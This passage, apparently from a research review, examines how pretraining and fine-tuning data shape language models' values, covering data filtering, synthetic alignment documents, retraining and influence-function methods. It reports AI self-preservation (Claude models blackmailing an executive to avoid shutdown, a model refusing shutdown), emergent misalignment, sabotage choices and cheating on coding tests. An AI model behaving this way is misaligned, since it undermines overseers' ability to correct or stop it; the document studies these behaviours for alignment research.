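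Opinions do seem to spread between topics. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on survey questions about one topic moved its answers on another topic closer to those of the people surveyed, in all but one combination of topics. The paper attributes this to overlap, since some questions about religion also concern politics or gender. The model may also have learned something about surveys in general, such as how much people tend to disagree. Either way, the other topics would make poor controls.

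The effect can be much broader. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this in one model to a small set of directions in its internal activity that existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced rates of up to 45.4%. If pretraining text can also shift such shared directions, it could affect the model's answers on any subject.

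A researcher can't measure the spillover on one topic and subtract the same amount everywhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies between questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. All three studies used fine-tuning, which concentrates on one kind of text far more than pretraining does, so the size of the effect in pretraining is unknown.

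### When no topic is untreated

Interference matters little when the outcome is narrow, such as memorisation of a passage. Pythia's first pass through its data covers almost 100 million passages, and any one of them contributes almost nothing to the model's general improvement on held-out text. Interference therefore probably doesn't undermine Lesci and colleagues' estimates of memorisation. It matters more for a general disposition, which affects answers on every topic.

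In an invented example, a developer picks 500 of 1,000 topics at random and inserts one text about honesty in each. Each text raises the model's honesty score on its own topic by β and on every other topic by κ. The treated topics rise by β + 499κ and the untreated ones by 500κ. The difference is

β − κ

With β = 0.05 and κ = 0.0002, the treated topics rise by 0.15 and the untreated topics by 0.10. The researcher reports an effect of 0.05, a third of the true change in the treated topics. If β equals κ, the texts act only on the general disposition, which cancels out as before, so the estimate is zero.

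Matching and cut-off designs, the usual remedy for confounding, make spillover worse. They use controls that resemble the treated units as closely as possible, and those are probably the topics with the largest spillover. For example, a text about honesty in accounting probably affects a model's answers about honesty in banking more than its answers about gardening, but banking is the better match in every other respect.

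A developer can reduce the problem by randomising whole groups of related topics, for example by inserting text on all financial topics or on none, so that banking no longer serves as a control for accounting. The estimate then includes spillover within each group, but the sample is smaller, and any change that reaches every group still cancels out.

### Random order and random insertion as instruments

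Developers usually shuffle their data before training, so the order of the texts is close to random. When the researcher measures the outcome determines what the order can be an instrument for. Halfway through a single pass, chance alone has determined which texts the model has trained on, so whether the shuffle placed a text in the first half can be an instrument for exposure to it up to that point. By the end of the pass, the model has trained on every text once, and the order has affected only when it trained on each. A comparison of early and late texts then estimates the effect of timing, which combines differences in the learning rate and in the time available for forgetting.

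Random order could in principle help researchers study a general disposition too. By chance, some stretches of training contain more about a subject than others, and a researcher could test whether a disposition shifts more after those stretches. But the differences are tiny. In Pythia, 1,000 steps cover about a million passages. If 0.1% of them concern the subject, its share typically varies between stretches by only about 0.003 percentage points. This difference is the same size as the invented threshold change that would have needed thousands of runs to detect, and it lasts only 1,000 steps.

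Deliberately inserting text can make the differences much larger. A developer could toss a coin before each stretch of 1,000 steps to decide whether to add text about honesty, and measure the model's honesty at the end of each stretch. Because this design compares stretches instead of topics, a change across the whole model no longer cancels out. But effects carry over, so a stretch without the text still reflects earlier stretches that had it. The design would estimate how quickly the text shifts the model's honesty, which may differ from how much of the shift remains at the end of training. None of the four studies uses this design.

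When a developer randomly chooses which topics to insert texts about, the assignment is a valid instrument for exposure to those texts, but only for estimating how they change answers about the chosen topics relative to answers about other topics. It also can't be used to estimate the effect of similar text that was already in the corpus, which has different authors and appears in different contexts.

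Bordt and Pawelczyk's comparison with an unmodified model would include the total effect on a general disposition, because that model trained on none of the inserted text. But the comparison uses two runs and gives one combined difference for all ten experiments. To learn how much of a change in disposition came from the text about honesty, a developer would need another run that leaves out only that text.

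## Retraining models with data added or removed

The most direct approach is full retraining, which Tice and colleagues used to study text about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied the content about AI. Each full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which they estimated cost $35,000.

### Four versions of one model

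The first version trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on web text from which a blocklist had removed most text about AI. The third and fourth trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote these documents in formats such as news articles, research papers and film plots, each about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other.

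The synthetic documents describe situations like those in 2,671 of the test questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions come from textbook chapters and have no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends to new situations. The table gives each model's share of misaligned choices, and also includes models that received the synthetic documents only late in training. The last column covers the 2,671 questions with matching documents, after post-training.

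| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | With matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misalignment text at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Alignment text throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
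| Alignment text in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Alignment text at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Filtering lowered the score on both sets of questions. Adding misalignment text throughout training raised the score only on the questions with matching documents. Adding alignment text had a much larger effect on both sets.

A model that guesses at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's average of 45% could mean either that it firmly prefers the misaligned action in almost half the scenarios or that it has hardly any preference in most of them.

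The best-controlled comparison is between the two models with synthetic documents throughout. Their documents cover the same scenarios in the same forms and similar amounts, but differ in what the AI does. The models' scores differ by 42 points on the first set of questions and 34 on the second. Synthetic text in general also seems to have side effects, which should mostly cancel out in this comparison. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the unfiltered model scored 66% after post-training, compared with 55% for the model with alignment text and 54% for the model with misalignment text.

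The effect also depends on how closely the documents resemble the test. Tice and colleagues tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The novels worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't generalise from a friendly companion to a decision about sabotage.

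### Does the effect survive post-training?

All the models then received the same post-training of about two million example conversations followed by preference tuning. The model with alignment text throughout still made misaligned choices 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. But the model with misalignment text throughout dropped to 27%, below both the unfiltered and the filtered model. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with misalignment text throughout made misaligned choices 21% of the time, and the unfiltered one 34%.

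The estimated effect of the misalignment text therefore changes sign, from +6 points before post-training to −8 after it. A researcher who could test only the finished models would conclude that training on text about scheming AIs made the model safer. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This fits the finding that models given the same kind of text only in midtraining or at the very end stayed worse than the unfiltered model. However, the score of the model given misalignment text throughout had already begun to fall sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the share of misalignment documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this early fall.

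Alignment text added late had the largest effect before post-training, but much of that effect disappeared afterwards. The model that received the text at the end went from 1% to 15%. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concern users' harmful requests rather than an AI that deceives its developers.

An effect can also be invisible until post-training is well under way. *Similar Models Learn Differently* starts from a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining and makes six copies, which differ only in their last 500 million tokens. One copy trained on web text and another on safety text, which included harmful requests, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts. After supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests at about the same rate. Preference tuning then reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage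 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The difference-in-differences is

32.2 − 24.0 = 8.2 points

The benefit appeared only when the safety text came last, and it nearly vanished when the final stretch was tiny compared with all earlier training. The standard deviation across three seeds was 0.9 points, but the seeds varied the post-training and testing, so it doesn't measure how much the result depends on chance in the pretraining stretch.

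Evidence is mixed on whether these effects last through still more training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 1.9 million conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions, and the differences in misalignment remained. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associate AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on question-and-answer pairs, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. One possible reason is that their documents came to only about five million tokens, while even the smallest alignment dose in the table was about 500 million. The two studies also differ in the base model, the value and the training method,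 so the dose may not fully explain the different results.

### The blocklist as an instrument

The filtered model also makes it possible to try out the instrumental-variables reasoning on a real measure of a disposition. The instrument is whether the blocklist ran, and the exposure is the share of the corpus that discusses AI. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and misaligned choices fell by 14 points. The Wald ratio is

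(31 − 45) / (0 − 9.30) ≈ 1.5

or about 1.5 points for each percentage point of the corpus. On the questions without matching documents it is about 1.9.

The denominator is probably too large, because the blocklist removed far more than discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues designed it to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the corpus, and accepted many false alarms. Some terms flagged a document on their own, including "transformer", the standard design for language models, so a page about electrical transformers might have been removed too. Other terms worked in pairs, such as "robot" with a word from a list that included "dangerous" and "goals", so a page describing a school robotics club's goals could match. One document flagged in midtraining was a podcast transcript, mostly an advertisement for a networking course, with a passing remark about conflict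 between humans and another intelligent species.

Suppose that only 3% of the corpus was truly relevant (an invented figure). The ratio becomes 14 / 3, or about 4.7 points per percentage point. This is three times the first estimate, even though the model, its answers and the removed text are the same. Exposure is again mismeasured, and here the error depends on the instrument because the count of removed text includes every passage wrongly flagged as relevant.

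The exclusion restriction still fails after correcting the denominator, because the filter also removed machine-learning tutorials, military news and science fiction about other non-human minds, and the refill replaced all the removed text with repeats of retained text. If these other changes lowered the score by 5 points (also an invented figure), the relevant 3% accounts for only 9 of the 14 points, and its effect is 3 points per percentage point instead of 4.7.

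Repetition is probably the smaller concern, because the filtered corpus has 453.5 billion unique tokens for a run of 500 billion, so the average document appears about 1.1 times. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven ability tests, against 49% for the unfiltered model, so a large loss of general ability is unlikely. But these tests don't measure tone or comprehension of the scenarios. On personality questions, the filtered base model gave answers that indicate manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy more often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and so answered closer to chance. Because the filter lowered misalignment on one test but raised undesirable traits on another, it may have changed the model's concept of "AI" more than its preferences.

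A placebo filter would remove text on an unrelated subject, such as medicine, amounting to 9.30% of the corpus, and refill the gap in the same way. If that also reduced misaligned choices, some of the 14-point reduction would not be due to removing text about AI. No model in the study was trained this way.

Even with a perfect blocklist, the treatment would combine kinds of text that have opposite effects. Adding similar amounts of text about AI raised the score by 6 points or lowered it by 36, depending on what the AIs in the text did. An estimate per percentage point of "text about AI" would average these effects, weighted by how common each kind of text was in this corpus, so it would poorly predict the effect of adding or removing any specific kind. A developer deciding whether to use this blocklist needs only the reduced-form effect, which was −14 points before post-training.

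### One training run per condition

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition because they couldn't afford repeats. Their error bars, mostly one or two points, show how much results varied across eight versions of the prompt. The earlier evidence on seed noise suggests that retraining on the same data with a different seed might change the results by more than that.

Nobody has measured how much scores on this test vary between seeds, but we can calculate how large that variation would have to be to explain the results. If scores have a standard deviation of s between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. A 14-point gap is then within the usual 95% range of chance if s is above about 5 points. The threshold is about 2 points for the 6-point increase from misalignment text and 13 points for the 36-point decrease from alignment text.

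The other models in the study provide some replication. Six base models received alignment text, at three different stages and with or without the filter, and all six made misaligned choices less than 10% of the time, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the filter helps is weaker. Among models with alignment text throughout training, those with the filter made misaligned choices 4% of the time and those without it 9%, but among models with alignment text only at the very end, the filtered one did slightly worse (3% against 1%). After post-training, the filter changed the score by no more than about 4 points in each of the four available comparisons without a system prompt. Training the filtered and unfiltered models once more would cost about $70,000, and would do more to establish whether the filter helps than testing the existing models on extra questions, however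 many.

The question format could also introduce error, but it can't explain much of the gap. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which pulls its score towards 50% because each question appears in both orders. If a model picks the first option 60% of the time, the upper end for most prompts in the study, a fifth of its answers depend on position rather than content. Correcting for that would lower the unfiltered model's score by only about one point.

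### A larger model and more realistic tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the alignment documents, a second on the same number of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, mostly through reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

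On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. The order disappeared on other tests. OpenAI used seven evaluations based on conversation, including one built from real ChatGPT traffic that tends to elicit deception. On five of them, the model given alignment documents and the model given misalignment documents scored about the same. The model given misalignment documents did better on another, which tests concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both models matched or beat the one that had received neither. On tests in which the models acted as agents, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the three had similar average scores.

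This is the strongest evidence against reading the original result as a change in the model's general disposition. If documents about well-behaved AIs made a model broadly more trustworthy, documents about badly behaved ones should not produce the same improvement. OpenAI suggests that either kind may make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, which could then learn good behaviour faster. Alternatively, the documents may have taught the models to recognise when someone is testing them. A fourth copy trained on 230,000 documents about something else would have shown whether the improvement depends on the subject.

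The experiment doesn't refute the original one, though. The 340 million tokens of documents were less than a tenth of what the smaller models received throughout training, they came in a single late stage, and each condition again had one run. The experiment does show that agreement on multiple-choice questions can occur without any detectable difference in how a model acts, so a retraining study can get cause and effect right and still measure the wrong outcome.

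### Tracing blackmail to stories about AI

Anthropic has gone further than other leading companies in attributing a specific behaviour to pretraining text. In a test using a fictional scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from training on other tasks, or safety training hadn't covered situations like this one and the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. They now think the third explanation is largely responsible, and that the models most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

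MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes a firmer version that Anthropic posted on X. The company said it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...".

The evidence comes only from adding text. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so this is good evidence that documents can change behaviour in situations they don't describe. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model reverts to a generic picture of AI when it doesn't identify with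 the character it learned in safety training.

But a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues achieved an even larger improvement on a similar set of tests, from 22% to about 1%, by training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas. That doesn't show that a shortage of such conversations on the internet caused the behaviour. If both remedies work, neither result identifies which text caused it.

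Their case against the other two explanations also has a gap. They argue that reinforcement learning was probably not the source of the misbehaviour because misbehaviour declined during it. But the runs in that experiment used tasks aimed at making the model harmless, which are the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The decline is therefore weak evidence about whether training on coding or other tasks increased it.

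In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices in a model much smaller than Claude, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. The direct test would be to pretrain a Claude model without the suspect stories, apply the same safety training and see whether it still resorts to blackmail. Anthropic has not reported such a test.

### Editing a stretch of training

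The *Rewriting History* method described earlier takes much less compute, because it reruns only one stretch of pretraining, with edited data. To choose which documents to edit, Nadkarni and colleagues pick test questions on which a saved model shows some behaviour, then look for text that might explain it in the stretch of pretraining before that model was saved.

Nadkarni and colleagues' study of gender bias comes closest to measuring a disposition. In a sentence such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", a model has to match "she" to one of the two people. Models tend to do this more accurately when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the profession. The researchers found documents that mention the relevant professions, swapped the gender of the pronouns, and retrained OLMo 2 models on the edited text. The bias decreased in models with one billion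 and seven billion parameters, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions.

Editing has a clear advantage over a blocklist. Swapping "he" for "she" leaves a document's length, subject, style and quality almost unchanged, so the edit has fewer other ways to affect the outcome, and no removed text has to be replaced. For some values, swapping words isn't enough. To reverse the message of an essay about whether AIs should accept correction, a developer would have to rewrite its arguments, which could also change its quality or tone.

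The design also allows for repeats. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version of the gender experiment three times, including the version with unedited text. The unedited reruns matter because the team had picked sentences on which the original model showed the bias, and some of those would have looked less biased on any rerun. They also found that training twice on the same data from the same starting point gives different results, which they attribute to how the work is spread across processors.

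However, the edited stretch of pretraining was short and early. For the larger model, it lasted 150 steps, starting at step 2,000, and the test came immediately afterwards. Much of the effect might fade over the rest of pretraining, and post-training might remove or amplify what remains. The estimate therefore measures only the immediate effect of editing one stretch of a partly trained model's data, which could differ greatly from the effect of editing the whole corpus.

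### Swapping the post-training

Another approach holds pretraining fixed and varies the fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* fine-tunes two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own instruction data and each other's. The study uses three seeds for each of the four combinations and measures 32 cognitive biases. One is anchoring, in which a model chooses to spend a larger share of a budget on something if it is first asked whether it would spend more than 74%.

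Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The study measures this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Even 0.104 indicates loose groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

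The result helps show whether post-training erases what a model learned in pretraining. It doesn't show which kind of text caused the biases, or even that text caused them, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and training method. Using three seeds makes the bias measurements more reliable, but the comparison still includes only two pretrained models.

The fine-tuning method may also have made pretraining look more influential than it is. To save computing power, the study used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. That could limit how much the instruction data can change a model. The Llama and Mistral versions reduce this concern because their developers had updated all the parameters.

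### What further training leaves out

Many studies, including the experiment with Chinese state media described earlier, train an existing model further instead of fully retraining it. This changes the question in several ways.

The most important limitation of adding data is that the original text stays in the training data. If a researcher adds stories about kind AIs, the model still trains on all the stories about cruel ones. The researcher therefore measures the effect of adding kind stories, which needn't match the effect of removing cruel ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding alignment text to the unfiltered corpus worked much better than removing text about AI, and doing both worked only slightly better than adding alignment text alone.

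The added text also comes late in training. The base model made misaligned choices 74% of the time when misalignment text was added at the very end, but 51% when about eleven times as much was spread throughout training. Using the 74% figure to estimate the effect of such text during ordinary pretraining would greatly overstate it.

Some substitutes change even more. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, on 8,880 of the misalignment documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. It acknowledges that this doesn't reproduce the original model, the scale of pretraining or the post-training. If the two studies disagreed about the documents' effect, any of these differences could be the reason.

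*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they trained on just before it. A developer deciding what to add to an existing base model through further training needs this comparison, but it doesn't show where the base model's own values came from.

### The effect of a change and the history of a model

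Full retraining identifies the effect of a specific change to the data under one training recipe. That effect can differ substantially under another recipe. For example, the blocklist lowered the misalignment score by 14 points in the ordinary corpus but by only 5 in the corpus with alignment text throughout.

Redundant text also makes it harder to find the origin of a value. Suppose that science fiction and forum debates about AI risk can each raise a model's rate of misaligned choices from 30% to 45%, and that having both raises it no further. Removing only one of them before retraining leaves the rate at 45%, but removing both lowers it to 30%. A developer who tested one source at a time would correctly measure an effect of zero each time, but would wrongly conclude that neither source mattered.

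Other documents may also make up for missing ones when a model learns facts. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that mention both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", just before the point where a model had originally learned it. The model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Accuracy fell to the baseline only when they replaced every document that mentioned either part. They suggest that earlier documents, or chains of related documents, could have taught the model what the replaced ones would have. Documents that teach values probably have even more substitutes, since a text can encourage deference or suspicion without mentioning AI.

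Applying a retraining result to a different model assumes that the change would have had a similar effect there. For a closed model such as Claude, an outsider can't check whether the corpus contains the same text, what else might substitute for it or how post-training would respond. The 14-point effect of the blocklist is evidence of what text about AI can do to a model. But how much of Claude's blackmail came from science fiction depends on Claude's own training, and can't be estimated from a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different corpus.

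## Influence functions: estimating the effect of data from the trained model

Anthropic has Claude's parameters and training corpus, which outsiders lack, so it could use influence functions to estimate how giving a text slightly more or less weight in training would change the model, without retraining it. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

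### Deriving the formula

Training a simple model means finding the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N texts:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

where L(zᵢ, θ) measures how badly the model predicts text zᵢ. Assume that J is strictly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training reaches that point. Now give one text, z, an extra weight ε. At the new lowest point the slope is again zero, so

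∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. If f(θ) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, the chain rule gives

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Adding a second copy of the text means setting ε to 1/N, and removing the text means setting it to −1/N. The predicted change in f is the influence multiplied by ε.

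The formula has a minus sign because ∇L points in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting the text, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. When f is the log-probability of an answer, a positive influence means the text makes the answer more likely. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the loss on a test example as f, so a positive influence there means the training text raises that loss.

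In an invented example, four texts take positions 2, 4, 4 and 10 on some scale, and the model is a single number θ with loss ½(θ − z)², where z is a text's position. The best θ is the average, 5. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H = 1, and if the output is θ itself, ∇f = 1. For the text at 10, ∇L = 5 − 10 = −5, and its influence is −1 × 1 × (−5) = 5. Removing it should change θ by −5/4 = −1.25. The true change is −1.67, because the average of the other three is 3.33. The estimate falls short because the formula is a linear approximation, which is less accurate for a change as large as removing a quarter of the data. With 1,000 texts, the shortfall from removing one would be only 0.1%.

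### Approximations for large models

A model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. The Hessian may also have no inverse, because the model's loss isn't convex. Researchers replace it with a simpler matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal (called damping). G is computed by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so with damping it always has an inverse.

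The inverse is still too large to compute directly. LiSSA approaches the answer through a series of small corrections, often thousands, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates its part of G as a product of two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of G has a trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have only a million entries each. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along the directions these matrices define.

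A researcher can also save work by calculating ∇fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, only once for each output and then multiplying the result by the gradient of each candidate text. But calculating those gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much computing as pretraining.

### A different question from retraining

People usually read an influence score as the result of leave-one-out retraining, meaning training again from scratch without the text. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace the gap between the two to five sources:

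- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the finished model. A loss that isn't convex has many low points, so the two can end in different places.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their current values.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches a low point. More training would change the model even if the data stayed the same.
- The formula extends a slope in a straight line.
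- The method for inverting the matrix is approximate.

In their experiments the first three caused most of the gap. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions accurately answer another question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If θˢ stands for the finished parameters, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ D(θ, θˢ; zᵢ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

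where D measures how far the model's prediction for text zᵢ has moved from the finished model's. In words, it adjusts the finished model to predict one text slightly worse while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same.

They tested five networks that recognise handwritten digits, removing one training example at a time, 20 times. The correlation between the influence scores and the actual changes in loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from scratch, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when they retrained from the finished parameters. With the PBRF, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction can easily arise by chance in 20 cases, so there is little or no evidence that the scores were related to the changes in loss after retraining from scratch.

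Bae and colleagues point out that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It works less well for explaining where a value came from. A text that changed the course of training early on could have a low score because the finished model no longer depends on it.

### An AI that refuses to be shut down

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) first applied the method to large language models. Before then, the largest models it had been applied to were image models with 300 million parameters. The paper used EK-FAC on four Anthropic research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text for most of its queries.

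In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. The output f was the log-probability of this reply. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about bishops in post-revolutionary America. For the largest model, they were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing. The top passage features Hal, a spaceship's computer that seems lonely and doesn't want its crew to leave. Another influential passage describes a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was imitating such texts at an abstract level rather than copying sentences.

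This is more direct evidence for the explanation that Anthropic later gave for Claude's blackmail, but no single story had much influence. An influence of 0.1 means that another copy of the passage would make the whole reply about 10% more likely. For eight queries on the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, so the replies evidently drew on a great many texts.

The result has several weaknesses. The reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, but the calculation used smaller pretrained models, so it can suggest which texts made a base model more likely to give such a reply, but not why the assistant gave it. Passages whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and the researchers usually left them out of their examples without knowing whether they were errors. They also analysed only some of each model's parameters, leaving out the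 attention layers, which carry information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) found that this omission lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 in a very small model.

Most importantly, Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF and not against retraining, which would have taken too much compute. They also found that a sentence naming an invented country's first president strongly influences the matching answer if the name comes last, but has little more influence than the name alone if the name comes first. They caution that actual training might generalise across word order in ways their local calculation doesn't capture.

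### Influence across training seeds

Even exact retraining gives an unstable estimate of a single example's effect. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) retrained small image classifiers many times with and without each training image, and tested whether the effect on each test image differed from zero. When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 for 500 colour photographs. Most effects were therefore indistinguishable from noise, even though each image was a far larger share of the data than any document in a pretraining corpus.

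Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, account for this randomness by defining a text's influence as the difference between two distributions of outcomes, one over training runs that include the text and one over runs that don't. Comparing the averages gives the usual causal effect, but a text can also change the spread. Suppose a model makes misaligned choices 30% of the time on average with or without a certain text, but runs with it range from 28% to 32% and runs without it from 10% to 50%. A developer who will train only one model has good reason to keep the text, although its average effect is zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that influence functions can arise as the limit of a method that differentiates through a long training run, without assuming a convex loss. This helps explain why the formula can be useful for neural networks.

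In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) treat influence as a hypothesis test. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average effects are equal, but the first is much more predictable. Their score measures, in standard deviations, how easily one could tell runs with an example from runs without it. They estimate it from a single run by comparing training batches that contain the example with batches that don't, although variation between batches is only a stand-in for variation between whole runs. Applied to the instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, the method reliably found planted examples that steer the model's opinions. That is encouraging for research on values, though planted examples in a small tuning set are probably much easier to find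 than the sources of an opinion in a pretraining corpus.

### Following the training path

Trajectory-based methods avoid the assumption that training has finished. They follow a small change in one update through all later updates. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, removing text z from step t changes the final loss on a test text by approximately

η ∇L(test, θ_T)ᵀ (1 − ηH_{T−1}) … (1 − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

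where T is the last step, each H is the Hessian at one step, and 1 stands for the identity matrix. Each factor in brackets describes how one later update shrinks, amplifies or redirects the change.

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a more complicated optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that ignoring this was a major source of error, and they derived a version for AdamW. They checked both versions by removing a text from one update and repeating the rest of training in the same order. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

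| Model and training | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These correlations are much better than the ones Bae and colleagues found, but they concern an easier question. The comparison holds the starting weights and data order fixed, so it measures a text's effect in one particular run. Deng and colleagues also found that errors grow with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the model sees the text. Full pretraining has far more steps than these short runs, so agreement would probably be worse for text seen early.

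*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, whose 18 training runs came up earlier, drops the test text altogether. It scores a text by how far training on it moves the parameters towards their final values:

‖θ_final − θ_before‖² − ‖θ_final − θ_after‖²

By this measure, literature contributes more early in pretraining, and science and technology contribute more later. The study has only saved checkpoints, so it approximates the steps between them. In the smallest model, the approximate score correlated with the exact score at 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late, but this check did not involve retraining. The measure is also hard to connect to values. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, a passage of random characters moved a model's parameters about as far as readable text did.

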